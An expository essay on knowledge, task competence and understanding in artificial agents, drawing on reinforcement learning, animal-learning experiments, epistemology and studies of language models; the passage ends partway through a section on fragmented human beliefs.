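# What it means for an artificial agent to understand its environment: knowledge and task competence

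## Task competence, knowledge and understanding: the basic terms

An artificial agent is a machine or program that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions in them. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot, and a language model that operates a web browser. People mostly judge such agents by whether they succeed at their assigned tasks. Whether an agent also knows anything about its surroundings is a separate question. Philosophers asked this question about people and psychologists asked it about rats long before computer scientists asked it about machines.

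Writers disagree about what it means for an agent to know its environment. Some take this knowledge to be an ability to act successfully. Others take it to be information that serves many tasks, a set of predictions, a model of how the world works, or a representation inside the system. The same agent can count as having knowledge under one account but not under another, so cases need to be described in terms that favour none of them.

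Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) describes its central cycle, in which the agent observes something and takes an action at each time step, the action changes the environment, and the agent receives a new observation. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects its observations and the results of its actions. A task is a goal or scoring rule within an environment, and one environment allows many tasks.

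### The delivery robot

One example of an agent is a delivery robot in a building of four rooms, A, B, C and D, which form a ring. Single doors join A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Each side of each door has a sign with the name of the room on the other side. The robot's environment includes the rooms, the doors, the signs and anyone who might lock a door.

A state is a description of the environment at a given moment that is sufficient to predict what follows from each action. Here it would list the room the robot is in, the direction it faces and which doors are open. This is enough to predict whether driving forward will take the robot into the next room or into a shut door. The list can leave out the colour of the walls, because no outcome depends on it. The robot observes only part of the state, since from room A it cannot see whether the door between B and C is open.

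An engineer trains two such robots on a single task, carrying parcels from A to C through B. Both always start in A, facing the door to B. The first robot stores a fixed sequence of movements: forward, turn right, forward. The second reads the signs it passes and stores a list of which rooms each door connects. It never enters D during training, but A and C each have a door marked D, so its list covers the whole ring. When given a goal, it searches the list for the route from its current position that passes through the fewest doors, all of them open. If two routes tie, it takes the one it used in training.

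The two robots have different policies. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed, and its goal if it has one, into an action. The first robot's policy ignores both the signs and the goal, but on the training task the two policies produce the same movements at every step. After a thousand deliveries, each robot has succeeded every time, and another thousand would not show a difference between them. Task competence means reliable success at a given task or set of tasks, however the agent achieves it, so the two robots are equally competent at the training task.

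Now suppose someone shuts the door between B and C. The first robot drives into B, turns right and hits the door. The second sees the shut door when it reaches B, removes it from its list, and goes back through A and D to C. If all the doors stay open instead and the engineer asks for a delivery to D, the first robot still takes the parcel to C, while the second drives straight from A to D, a room it has never visited. The second robot's delivery to D is an example of transfer, the use of something learned in one task to succeed at another.

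If no door ever shuts and nobody ever asks for D, the list has no use. If the installer had hung a false sign on the door between C and D, the second robot would have stored a false entry and still delivered every parcel to C. A robot can therefore have a perfect record on the training route with a correct list, a partly false one or no list at all.

Psychologists have run a similar experiment on rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze, in which the experimenter always releases the rat from the north arm and puts food in the west arm. The rat can find the food by heading for that place in the room or by turning right at the crossing, and during training both strategies produce the same path. The experimenter then tests the rat from the south arm. A rat that turns right, into the east arm, has learned the turn, while a rat that turns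 left, into the west arm, has learned the place. Most rats go to the place after limited training, but most repeat the turn after extensive training. Continued training changed how the rats found the food, and counting their successes would not have revealed the change.

The pattern has exceptions. Bare surroundings and stress both make rats more likely to rely on fixed turns, and rats that swim to a platform instead of running for food often show no early preference for place. Frank Restle, a psychologist who surveyed the early experiments, concluded that rats are not by nature place learners or turn learners. To find out which kind of learning an animal relies on, researchers have to test each case in a setup where the two kinds would produce different behaviour. Similarly, Kearney and colleagues argue that evaluating a machine's knowledge differs from evaluating its task performance, although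 researchers often measure what an agent has learned about its world by the reward it collects on its main task or by the accuracy of its predictions.

### Learning that performance does not show

The first robot succeeds but has learned very little about the building. An agent can also learn a lot about its environment and still perform badly, and the best-known evidence for this comes from the American psychologist Edward Tolman. Many of his contemporaries held that animals learn only by reinforcement, in which food or some other reward strengthens the response that led to it. *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008) describes how Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested this in 1930 by running three groups of rats through a difficult maze and counting their wrong turns. The first group found food at the end of every run, the second never did, and the third found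 it only from the eleventh day on.

If learning required reward, the first group's errors should have fallen steadily and the second group's should have stayed high. The third group should have made no progress until day 11, and then improved at the pace of the first group's early days. Instead, both the second and third groups improved somewhat without food. Once food appeared, the third group caught up with the first and then did better. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the data, shows the third group doing as well as the first on day 12, after only one rewarded run.

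Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the maze during the ten days without a food reward, and that reward affects whether an animal shows what it has learned. He called this latent learning. An observer who scored the rats on day 10 would have rated them well below the first group and badly underestimated what they had learned about the maze.

In a later experiment, published in 1946, Tolman, B. F. Ritchie and D. Kalish blocked the alley that had led rats to food and offered them 18 others. A rat that had merely learned to run down the original alley should have picked one next to it, but few did. By far the most common choice, Ormrod reports, was an alley that ran more or less directly towards where the food had been. Tolman reviewed such results in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948) and proposed that a rat forms its impressions into something like a map, which shows routes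 and how places relate. He added that these maps differ in breadth. A narrow "strip-map" gets the animal from one point to another but fails when the starting point changes, whereas a broad map lets it find new routes. The first delivery robot has at most a strip-map. Tolman thought that too much repetition of one path was one cause of narrow maps, which fits what the plus-maze later showed about long training.

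Researchers disagree about how much these experiments prove. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found several persistent errors, including the claims that latent learning shows unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that cognitive maps are the only possible explanation. The data give some support to his first criticism. Rats in the groups without food also came to make fewer errors in the maze, so something else, perhaps release from the maze, may have rewarded them a little.

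Scholars also disagree about what Tolman meant. On the usual reading, he had discovered mental representations, inner maps that guide behaviour. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the map was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour that psychology studies, and sometimes a literal diagram of them on paper. Delmore points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps in the remaining twelve years of his career and continued to describe his theoretical concepts as aids to thinking. *Ambivalent Tolman*, a paper on his place in the history of psychology, attributes part of the confusion to his ambiguous prose.

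These disputes don't change the finding that matters for artificial agents. A single meal is too little to teach a rat a difficult maze, so the late-fed rats must have learned most of what they used on day 12 before that meal, whatever rewarded them then and whatever form the learning took in their brains.

### Knowing that something is so

The discussion so far doesn't settle whether the second robot, or the rat, *knows* anything. Philosophers have mostly studied knowledge of facts, such as knowing that a certain door leads to room D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the classical view that a person knows something is so if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers often present this as the traditional view, although its twentieth-century critics were the first to spell it out.

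The truth condition is the least controversial, since nobody can know what is false. Belief here means outright belief, something close to being sure. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires it. Colin Radford described a man who answers most questions in a history quiz correctly but thinks he is only guessing. Radford held that the man knows the answers because he once learned them and never forgot them. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Plato made a similar point in the *Theaetetus* about a jury whom a lawyer persuades of something that happens to be true.

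In everyday speech, people often count a correct answer as knowledge. A teacher asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may simply count the right answers. Some philosophers accept this as a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, though most of them also recognise a stronger sense and think it is the one worth explaining. A test score alone supports, at most, the claim that someone knows in the weak sense.

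Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that the classical conditions are not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief is also justified. In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His belief is true and justified, but he does not know it, because it is true on account of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and deduces that either Jones owns a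 Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith chose at random. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith again has a justified true belief without knowledge.

Both cases involve reasoning from a false belief, so we might add the condition that knowledge must not rest on inference from anything false. An example Alvin Goldman gave in 1976 shows that this condition is not enough. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and by chance he looks at the only real barn there. He correctly believes that he is looking at a barn, and he did not infer this from anything false, yet most readers judge that he does not know it. Philosophers have since tried many other conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no analysis has won wide acceptance.

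It is unclear whether the second robot meets the classical conditions for knowledge. Its entry for the door between C and D is true, but it is debatable whether a stored entry that guides action is a belief. Whether the entry is justified depends on the theory of justification. Process reliabilists count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, so reading accurate signs should qualify. Philosophers who tie justification to the subject's own experience would first ask whether the robot has any experience.

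A robot can also be right by the kind of luck Gettier described. Suppose the installer mixed up the signs and hung them at random, but each happened to end up on the right door. The robot's list is then correct, and the robot will pass every test in the building, including the delivery to D. But it is right about the doors only by luck, as Henry is about the barn. Success at new tasks is much better evidence than success at the old one, but it cannot rule out this kind of luck. To detect it, we would have to examine how the robot got its list.

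### Knowing how, understanding and a clash of words

Knowing a fact means standing in the right relation to a truth, such as that a door joins rooms C and D. Knowing how to do something means being able to do it in the way a cyclist can ride a bicycle, and philosophers since Gilbert Ryle have debated whether this is a form of knowing facts. On most accounts, understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Someone who understands the ring of rooms sees why every room remains reachable if any one door is shut, while shutting any two splits the building into two separate parts.

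Competence here means success at tasks, which is nearly the opposite of what linguists mean by the word. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations, where lapses of memory and attention interfere. By day 10 the late-fed rats had learned the maze, so they had competence in Chomsky's sense, but their performance did not show it, and they lacked task competence until the food arrived. The first delivery robot has complete task competence on its route, though Chomsky's term would hardly apply to it.

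## Knowledge as the ability to act successfully

The second delivery robot can take a parcel to any room in the ring, while the first can only take one from A to C. Some philosophers would describe the difference in what the robots know entirely by what each can do. On their view, knowing something is being able to do certain things, and an entry in a memory counts as knowledge only because of what the agent can do with it. This view is attractive for machines because an engineer can test what a robot can do without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

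### Ryle's regress argument

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the view its classic defence in "Knowing How and Knowing That" (1946) and *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that most philosophers had tried to reduce know-how, such as knowing how to play chess, to knowledge of facts, such as knowing that bishops move diagonally. They supposed that a person acts intelligently by first considering a true proposition about how to act and then applying it, so that a cook would have to go over the recipe before making each dish. Ryle imagined a good chess player teaching a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player may memorise them all and still play stupidly, because he cannot apply them.

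Ryle's main argument is a regress, which we can set out in four premises:

1. Anyone who does something intelligently uses knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowledge of how to do something is knowledge that some proposition is true.
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person must consider the proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly, and only intelligent considering leads to intelligent action.

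Suppose a chess player makes an intelligent move. By the first three premises, she has considered a proposition about how to move. She must have considered it intelligently, picking a maxim that fits the position, so she used knowledge of how to do that. This knowledge is also knowledge of a proposition, which she must have considered intelligently too, and so on without end, so she could never move. People do make intelligent moves, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

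Ryle thought that know-how takes more than a record of success. Someone who knows how to do a thing also notices mistakes, corrects them and copes with new circumstances. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks without a fault, but we don't call either intelligent. By this standard, the first delivery robot, which drives into the shut door, is closer to the clock.

"Knowing How" (2001), by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, defends the second premise by arguing that no single reading makes all the other premises true. People digest food without knowing how to digest it, so only intentional actions require know-how. Someone who opens a door by turning the knob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, but rarely stops to consider this. If "considering" means something automatic that happens even in this case, it isn't an intentional action and requires no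 know-how, so the regress stops after one step. If it means deliberate reflection, people often use what they know without it, so the regress never starts.

Stanley and Williamson hold that a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if, for some way of riding, she knows that it is a way for her to ride. They point out that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play, although she no longer can, so know-how can't simply be an ability. One objection is that someone could watch a cyclist, know that "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off at once. Stanley and Williamson reply that the rider has to know this fact in a practical way. They compare a man who sees in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire but doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He knows a fact about himself, but not in the way that would make him act. John Koethe objected in 2002 that knowing a way of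 riding "practically" seems to amount to knowing how to ride, in which case the account relies on the know-how it was meant to explain.

The second robot shows that both sides are partly right. Its list of doors is a set of facts, but the list can't move the robot without a routine that searches it and turns the wheels. The engineer couldn't replace that routine with another entry, such as "search for the shortest route", because the robot would then need a routine for reading and following that entry. Ryle's regress would apply to any machine that had to look up every step, but actual computers avoid it because their circuits carry out basic instructions without looking anything up. Stanley and Williamson say roughly the same about the person at the door.

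### Information that can guide action

Ryle also held that knowing a fact depends on know-how. He contrasted the "museum-possession" of knowledge with its "workshop-possession", and said that a silly person can have plenty of information without ever knowing how to use it to answer a particular question. The chapter *Active Knowledge*, by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, applies a similar idea to research, where knowing how to set off a nuclear chain reaction or make a new super-heavy element seems as much a part of scientific knowledge as any theory.

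The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker combines the two sides by defining knowledge as having information and the capacity to guide one's action by it. A photograph of the door signs contains information about the building but cannot act on it. The first delivery robot acts, but its only information about which doors join which rooms is whatever its three stored movements reflect. The second robot has information about how the rooms connect and can use it to guide its actions.

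Piccinini and Hetherington go further and analyse knowing a fact as having and exercising the know-how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action when needed and store traces of it. On this analysis, the robot whose list is correct only because signs hung at random ended up on the right doors doesn't know which rooms the doors join. It can act on its list, but the list isn't grounded in the doors.

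So the more careful versions of the ability view already make knowledge depend on where the information came from, as well as on ability. They don't specify how wide a range of actions the information must be able to guide, and accounts of knowledge differ a great deal on this.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Chatbots gave the ability view a new use. Large language models learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and they can answer questions on most subjects without ever having seen or handled anything. Yildirim and Paul (2023) proposed in *From task structures to world models* that such systems have "instrumental knowledge", which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities, including the ability to perform tasks that people set it across many domains.

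They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people ordinarily have, which requires a world model. They use "world model" to mean a simplified representation that preserves the causal structure of things and processes. A computer game's physics engine is an example, because its variables affect one another much as the weights and positions of real objects do. Someone has worldly knowledge that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball if she uses such a model to grasp it.

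Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, this question ten times, and it answered correctly every time. They then asked whether it is easier to balance a sphere on a cube or a cube on a sphere. In eight of ten attempts, GPT-4 chose the cube on the sphere. They suggest that it may have treated the task as a comparison between two phrases and relied on patterns in how words occur together, which are a good guide only for common phrases. The change of words would be unlikely to confuse a person who pictures the objects.

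A system that only predicts words can acquire abilities because text from the internet contains many tasks that nobody labelled as such. The abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") usually comes before a summary, and a sentence that appears in both French and English is an example of translation. To predict the next word well, a model has to identify which task the text belongs to, which Yildirim and Paul call inferring the task structure. They regard translation as a plausible case of instrumental knowledge with little or no worldly knowledge behind it. Similarly, a person can always press the right button on a television remote with no idea how the signal reaches the set.

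The sphere and cube example is a problem for the definition, however. Yildirim and Paul say that a system shows instrumental knowledge of a proposition when it has the general abilities and can infer the proposition in response to a prompt. By this test, GPT-4 knew the fact about the ball and the box. A sphere on a cube is geometrically the same arrangement, yet GPT-4 mostly got it wrong. Either it knew a physical fact and lost it when the wording changed, or it knew something about the wording. The second description seems to fit better, which makes it doubtful that the knowledge was about balls and boxes.

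L. A. Paul returned to the distinction in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, taking as a premise that language models seem to have no world models. This is disputed, and her earlier article with Yildirim gives some of the reasons. It describes a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed appropriately. Paul and Yildirim found weaker evidence for models trained on ordinary text. One study of colour words reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between the models' internal arrangement of colours and the way people perceive them. The wider dispute is over whether language models have human-like capacities or only match patterns. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace it to deep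 disagreements about language and cognition.

Yildirim and Paul's earlier, more moderate position fits this evidence better. They suggested that world models take many resources to run, that rough ones are good enough for most tasks, and that a language model will therefore acquire as much worldly knowledge as its usual tasks make worthwhile. On that view, a system can have much worldly knowledge about one subject and almost none about another.

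A thermostat is a standard test for definitions of this kind. It registers the temperature and turns on the heating when it gets too cold, so it seems to have information and the capacity to guide action by it. Paul denies that thermostats have instrumental knowledge. The 2023 definition gives a reason to exclude them, since a thermostat has one task, fixed by its wiring, and never has to work out what someone is asking of it. But the same reason would exclude the second delivery robot, which only carries parcels, even though its list preserves the layout of the rooms and so comes close to a world model in Yildirim and Paul's sense. They wrote their definition for language models, and breadth across many domains is a strange requirement for a robot that is supposed to know one building.

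### The objection that models are tools

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the idea that language models have knowledge. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People make and use these things to find their way and to calculate, and the knowledge belongs to the people. They argue that a language model is likewise a tool that performs our tasks and has no tasks of its own, and that its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

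Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental". In the study of animal learning, it refers to what a creature learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat finds out that pressing a lever brings food. Prediction doesn't require this kind of learning. Someone who sees lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can predict that green follows red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction from observations can give a system the notion of making something happen, which people develop through their own purposeful actions. The person with the remote has an advantage over GPT-4 here, since she has learned what her button does by pressing it.

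Yildirim and Paul conceded in their original article that it takes a "leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover the causal structure of the world. Goddu and colleagues identify three leaps: that a model of something could become the thing it models, that processing patterns of words could be a way to acquire causal knowledge, and that language models are agents.

Evidence in the original article could help answer the second charge. The Othello program learned only from sequences of moves, yet researchers could find a representation of the board in its internal activity and change its predictions by altering that representation. This is more structure than the person watching the traffic lights needs. But the program predicted legal moves and wasn't trying to win, so this structure falls far short of knowledge of what one's own moves bring about. The traffic-light example also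 fits language models imperfectly, because much of the text they are trained on describes what happened when people did something.

Whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on how it learned. The map analogy works best for a program that only continues text. The second delivery robot contains a map, but it also reads signs, chooses routes and crosses doors off its list when it finds them shut. A language model that operates a browser and receives the result of each click is similar. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the robot has no use for parcels and is still doing our task. That is true, but if it were enough to rule out knowledge, no artificial agent would know anything, and we would need another word for what the second robot has and the first lacks. Their argument bears on whether machines have purposes of their own, but it does much less to show that a machine can't possess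 information and act on it.

### The machine with every answer in a table

If knowledge is an ability, it shouldn't matter how the ability comes about. The philosopher Ned Block challenged a similar idea about intelligence in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Alan Turing had proposed judging machines by whether a person exchanging typed messages with them can tell them from a human being. Block imagined a machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the reply that comes next. The machine would pass the test, but Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

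His verdict is about intelligence, and it doesn't follow that the machine lacks knowledge. A child who has memorised that seven times eight is 56 knows it, even though she recalls it rather than calculating it. The machine can tell the judge that Vienna is the capital of Austria, correct him if he says Salzburg, and mention Vienna again half an hour later when it is relevant. On a pure ability view, there are no grounds for denying that the machine knows this.

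Suppose an engineer builds a small version of the machine, a third delivery robot with no list of doors and no search routine. She works out what movement the second robot would make for every combination of its room (four), its heading (four), its destination (four) and the doors it has found open or shut (16 combinations), and stores the results in a table of 4 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 entries. In this building the third robot does everything the second does, including the detour through D and the delivery to D.

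The second and third robots respond differently when the engineer changes what is inside them. If she deletes the second robot's entry for the door between C and D, it stops using that door on every route. No single entry in the third robot's table stands for that door, and deleting one makes the robot fail in only one of 1,024 situations. The robots also differ if a builder cuts a new door between A and C. The second robot reads the sign, adds the door to its list and uses it whenever that shortens a delivery, while the third robot's table has no place for the new door.

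The third robot's table contains information about the building, because the engineer would have filled it in differently if the doors had been elsewhere. But it contains that information only as instructions for particular situations, and it is unclear whether this is enough under Stalnaker's definition. If having information requires something that can guide many different actions and that the system can revise in one place, then neither the third robot nor Block's machine has it. If reliable guidance is enough, both know a great deal but are unintelligent. This second reading is more faithful to the idea that knowledge is ability. The stricter reading matches what most people would say about the new door, but it adds a requirement about how a system stores information, and we can't tell whether a system meets that requirement from a list of its successes.

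Block's machine can't actually be built, because there are more possible conversations than any physical store could hold. He accepted this and argued only that the machine is possible in principle. Yildirim and Paul similarly observe that language models' networks are too small to memorise their training text and so have to compress it. They suggest that compression may lead a system to recover the processes that produced the text, though the same data can be compressed in many ways, some of which recover very little. Broad success is therefore fairly good evidence that a system doesn't work like Block's table, but weaker evidence about how it does work.

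### Models that state the right move and make another

Ryle's bad chess player can recite every maxim and still not play by them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found something similar in language models. They used the multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player presses one of several buttons at each step. Each button gives random rewards around its own average, which the player doesn't know, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The player has to balance pressing the best button found so far, which may mean missing a better one, against trying new buttons, which can waste steps on bad ones.

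The well-known UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm handles this by giving each button a value and pressing the one with the highest. In its standard form, the value after *t* presses is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after ten presses, red has an average reward of 0.5 over six presses and blue has 0.3 over two. Red's value is about 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38 and blue's is about 0.3 + 1.52 = 1.82, so UCB ranks blue above red even though red's average reward is higher. The bonus for an unpressed button, where *n* is zero, is treated as infinite, so UCB presses every button once before it repeats any.

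The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google language model, to write out the algorithm, compute the values and then act on them (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model's network). It played 64 games of 50 steps each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button to which it gave the highest value really had the highest value, which happened in 87% of cases. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model often took what they call the greedy action, pressing the highest-valued button among those it had already tried. They report 58% greedy actions against 21% for the button that was best overall, although their introduction puts the greedy share at 64%. By these definitions the two choices can differ only when the best button is one the model has never pressed, so the model repeatedly worked out that it should try a new button and then pressed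 one it had already tried.

Other experiments in the study support the same conclusion. With ten buttons and 50 steps, the same model tried only about 65% of the buttons on average, even when it reasoned in writing before each press, and it hardly tried new ones after the first ten steps. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the model performed almost as well as UCB. It could evidently choose well among options it had some experience of, but it explored too little to get that experience on its own.

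Gemma's errors went mostly in one direction, towards buttons it had already pressed. That looks more like a competing habit than like random slips by a model that knows what to do, and a habit that regularly overrides a calculation is a reason to doubt that the calculation guides the action. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, makes the general point that mistakes don't show that a mind lacks a capacity. People who are drunk or sleepy make errors in every kind of reasoning, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. But a tired person's errors usually go in various directions, unlike Gemma's.

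It is also uncertain whether the habit reduced the model's rewards. In games with 20 buttons, the versions of Gemma with 9 and 27 billion parameters gave up less reward than UCB over 50 steps. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short games, which leave UCB little time to benefit from its trials. A familiar button can therefore be a sensible choice when few presses remain. The 58% reflects the model's failure to act on its own figures as instructed, which doesn't always mean doing badly at the game.

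The researchers then trained the smaller versions of Gemma by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reasoning that led to good results. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing new ones raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. They conclude that such training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but these figures measure exploration, not how often a model's press agrees with its calculation. In another test, they trained models to imitate UCB, either with written reasoning or with the button presses alone, and both did about as well as the algorithm. A model can thus learn to play the strategy without writing out the calculation, which the larger Gemma got right but did not follow.

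These findings concern small and medium-sized models from 2024. Schmied and colleagues expected larger models to behave in the same way but didn't test any, so their percentages are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The case still helps to decide what it should mean to require that knowledge guide action. Gemma knew which button had the highest value, since it calculated this correctly far too often for luck. It could also use the figures in writing, which is itself a kind of action, but it did not know how to play by them. Stanley and Williamson could say that it knew of a way to play without knowing it in the practical way, and Ryle would say that it had the algorithm in the museum and not in the workshop. Both descriptions allow that a system can have information ready for one kind of action, such as stating an answer, and fail to use it in another, such as pressing a button. On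 Stalnaker's definition, then, we can't fully answer whether Gemma knows until we specify which actions the information is supposed to guide.

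## Knowledge as information usable in many tasks

Several philosophers and psychologists have held that knowledge must be able to guide many different actions. On their view, information that serves only one task isn't knowledge, however well the agent performs that task.

In 1981, the British philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a food after it made the rat ill with a man who avoids the same food because he believes it is poisonous. The man can also use his belief to warn his children, poison an enemy or kill himself, depending on what else he believes and wants. The rat can only refuse the food, so Evans concluded that it has a disposition to avoid the food but no belief that it is poisonous.

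### States that help to produce beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, drew a similar line within the human mind, between beliefs and "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. A native speaker of English who hears a new sentence can judge at once whether it is grammatical, but she can't say how she does it. Some mechanism in her mind presumably stores information about English grammar that she can't consult.

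In another example, from vision, the psychologist Béla Julesz showed each of a viewer's eyes a pattern of random dots. The two patterns were identical except that he had shifted one section sideways, and viewers saw that section float in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but the viewers could report only the depth. In an experiment by E. H. Hess, men compared two almost identical photographs of a face and regularly preferred the one in which he had enlarged the pupils. Most couldn't point to any difference.

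According to Stich, such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can ordinarily report their beliefs and become conscious of them when asked. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is mistaken, and her own language mechanism uses that rule. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule plays no part in her reasoning. If she read about the rule in a journal and accepted it, she would draw the conclusion at once.

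Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so the second difference is more useful here. In the pupil experiment, some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thought that the question would then have led them to form a new belief, whereas a woman who gives her mother's maiden name is reporting something she already believed. Similarly, when a system gives the right answer only after a hint, it may not have had the knowledge before the hint.

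In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans gave a further reason to expect beliefs to be flexible. According to his "generality constraint", anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the door is shut and the window is open can also think that the door is open and the window is shut. If she couldn't, we would suspect that she had no idea of the door, only a response to one situation.

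The delivery robot with a list of doors meets the constraint because it can mark any door as open or shut, while the robot with the table of situations fails because it has no parts to recombine. But a small system can meet the constraint easily. Four doors and two properties allow eight simple thoughts, and the robot with the list can form all of them. A language model that deals with thousands of subjects but fails on a few odd combinations does worse by this standard, though it has far more information. The constraint is therefore a test of how a system represents facts and a poor measure of how much it knows.

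### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) asked how flexible knowledge could develop. They distinguished knowledge that is in a system from knowledge that is available to it. Annette Karmiloff-Smith's *Beyond modularity* described "representational redescription", by which information already in a child's mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge that the child can use.

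One of her experiments, with Bärbel Inhelder, asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Four- and five-year-olds balanced most of them by feel, sliding each block until it stopped tipping. Six- and seven-year-olds placed every block at its middle, failed with the weighted ones and often declared them impossible to balance. Eight- and nine-year-olds could balance both kinds. The six- and seven-year-olds had formed an explicit theory that things balance at the middle, which they could apply to new blocks. The theory was wrong for the weighted blocks, so the children did worse at the task while they were learning something more general than a feel for each block.

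Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that the neural networks of their time were still at the stage of the youngest children. A network that has learned a task stores that knowledge in the strengths of its connections. Researchers can analyse its activity and find, for example, that it groups nouns and verbs, but the network can't pick out that grouping and use it for something else without further training. The network has this knowledge only in the sense that its behaviour depends on it. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, agreed that the field needed a model of a mind that, in Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's words, "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented".

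Flexible use may not require a new representation. Carassa and Tirassa argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model is about how a system uses its knowledge rather than how it represents it. A child who learns to talk about something she could already do may have a second, more explicit copy of the information, or she may have found new ways to use the copy she had. Her behaviour would look much the same either way.

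### The argument in three steps

Together, these writers support an argument with the following premises:

1. To know a fact, a system must have a belief, or something that works like one, with that fact as its content.
2. A belief can combine with the system's other beliefs and serve many different goals.
3. Information locked into one task can do neither.

It follows that information locked into one task is not knowledge.

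The link between knowledge and belief is traditional, although Radford's hesitant quiz-taker raises doubts about it. Chomsky would reject it for a different reason, because he says that speakers know the rules of their grammar. His disagreement with Stich is partly about the word "know". Both can accept that the rules guide a speaker's judgements and that she can't reason from them. The difference between guiding judgements and being available for reasoning is the one that matters for predicting what a system can do.

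The claim about locked information is true almost by definition, but it is hard to show that any particular piece of information is locked. An agent that fails at a new task may lack the information, or it may have the information but be unable to use it for that task. An agent might overcome the second problem by itself, with a hint, or only through more training. The young children who balanced blocks by feel later developed theories of balance without anyone altering their brains. A failed test shows that an agent didn't use some information under the conditions of that test, but it doesn't show that the agent was unable to use it.

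The remaining claim, that beliefs combine freely, has drawn the strongest criticism. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people put into words are less integrated than Stich's contrast suggests, and that the states they don't put into words are more integrated. If so, both kinds of state meet his standard imperfectly, and it can't be used to separate real beliefs from other states.

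### Human knowledge is also tied to contexts

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described a confusion of his own. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that they belonged to separate "fragments" of his thinking. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and for a long time he never used all three beliefs together.

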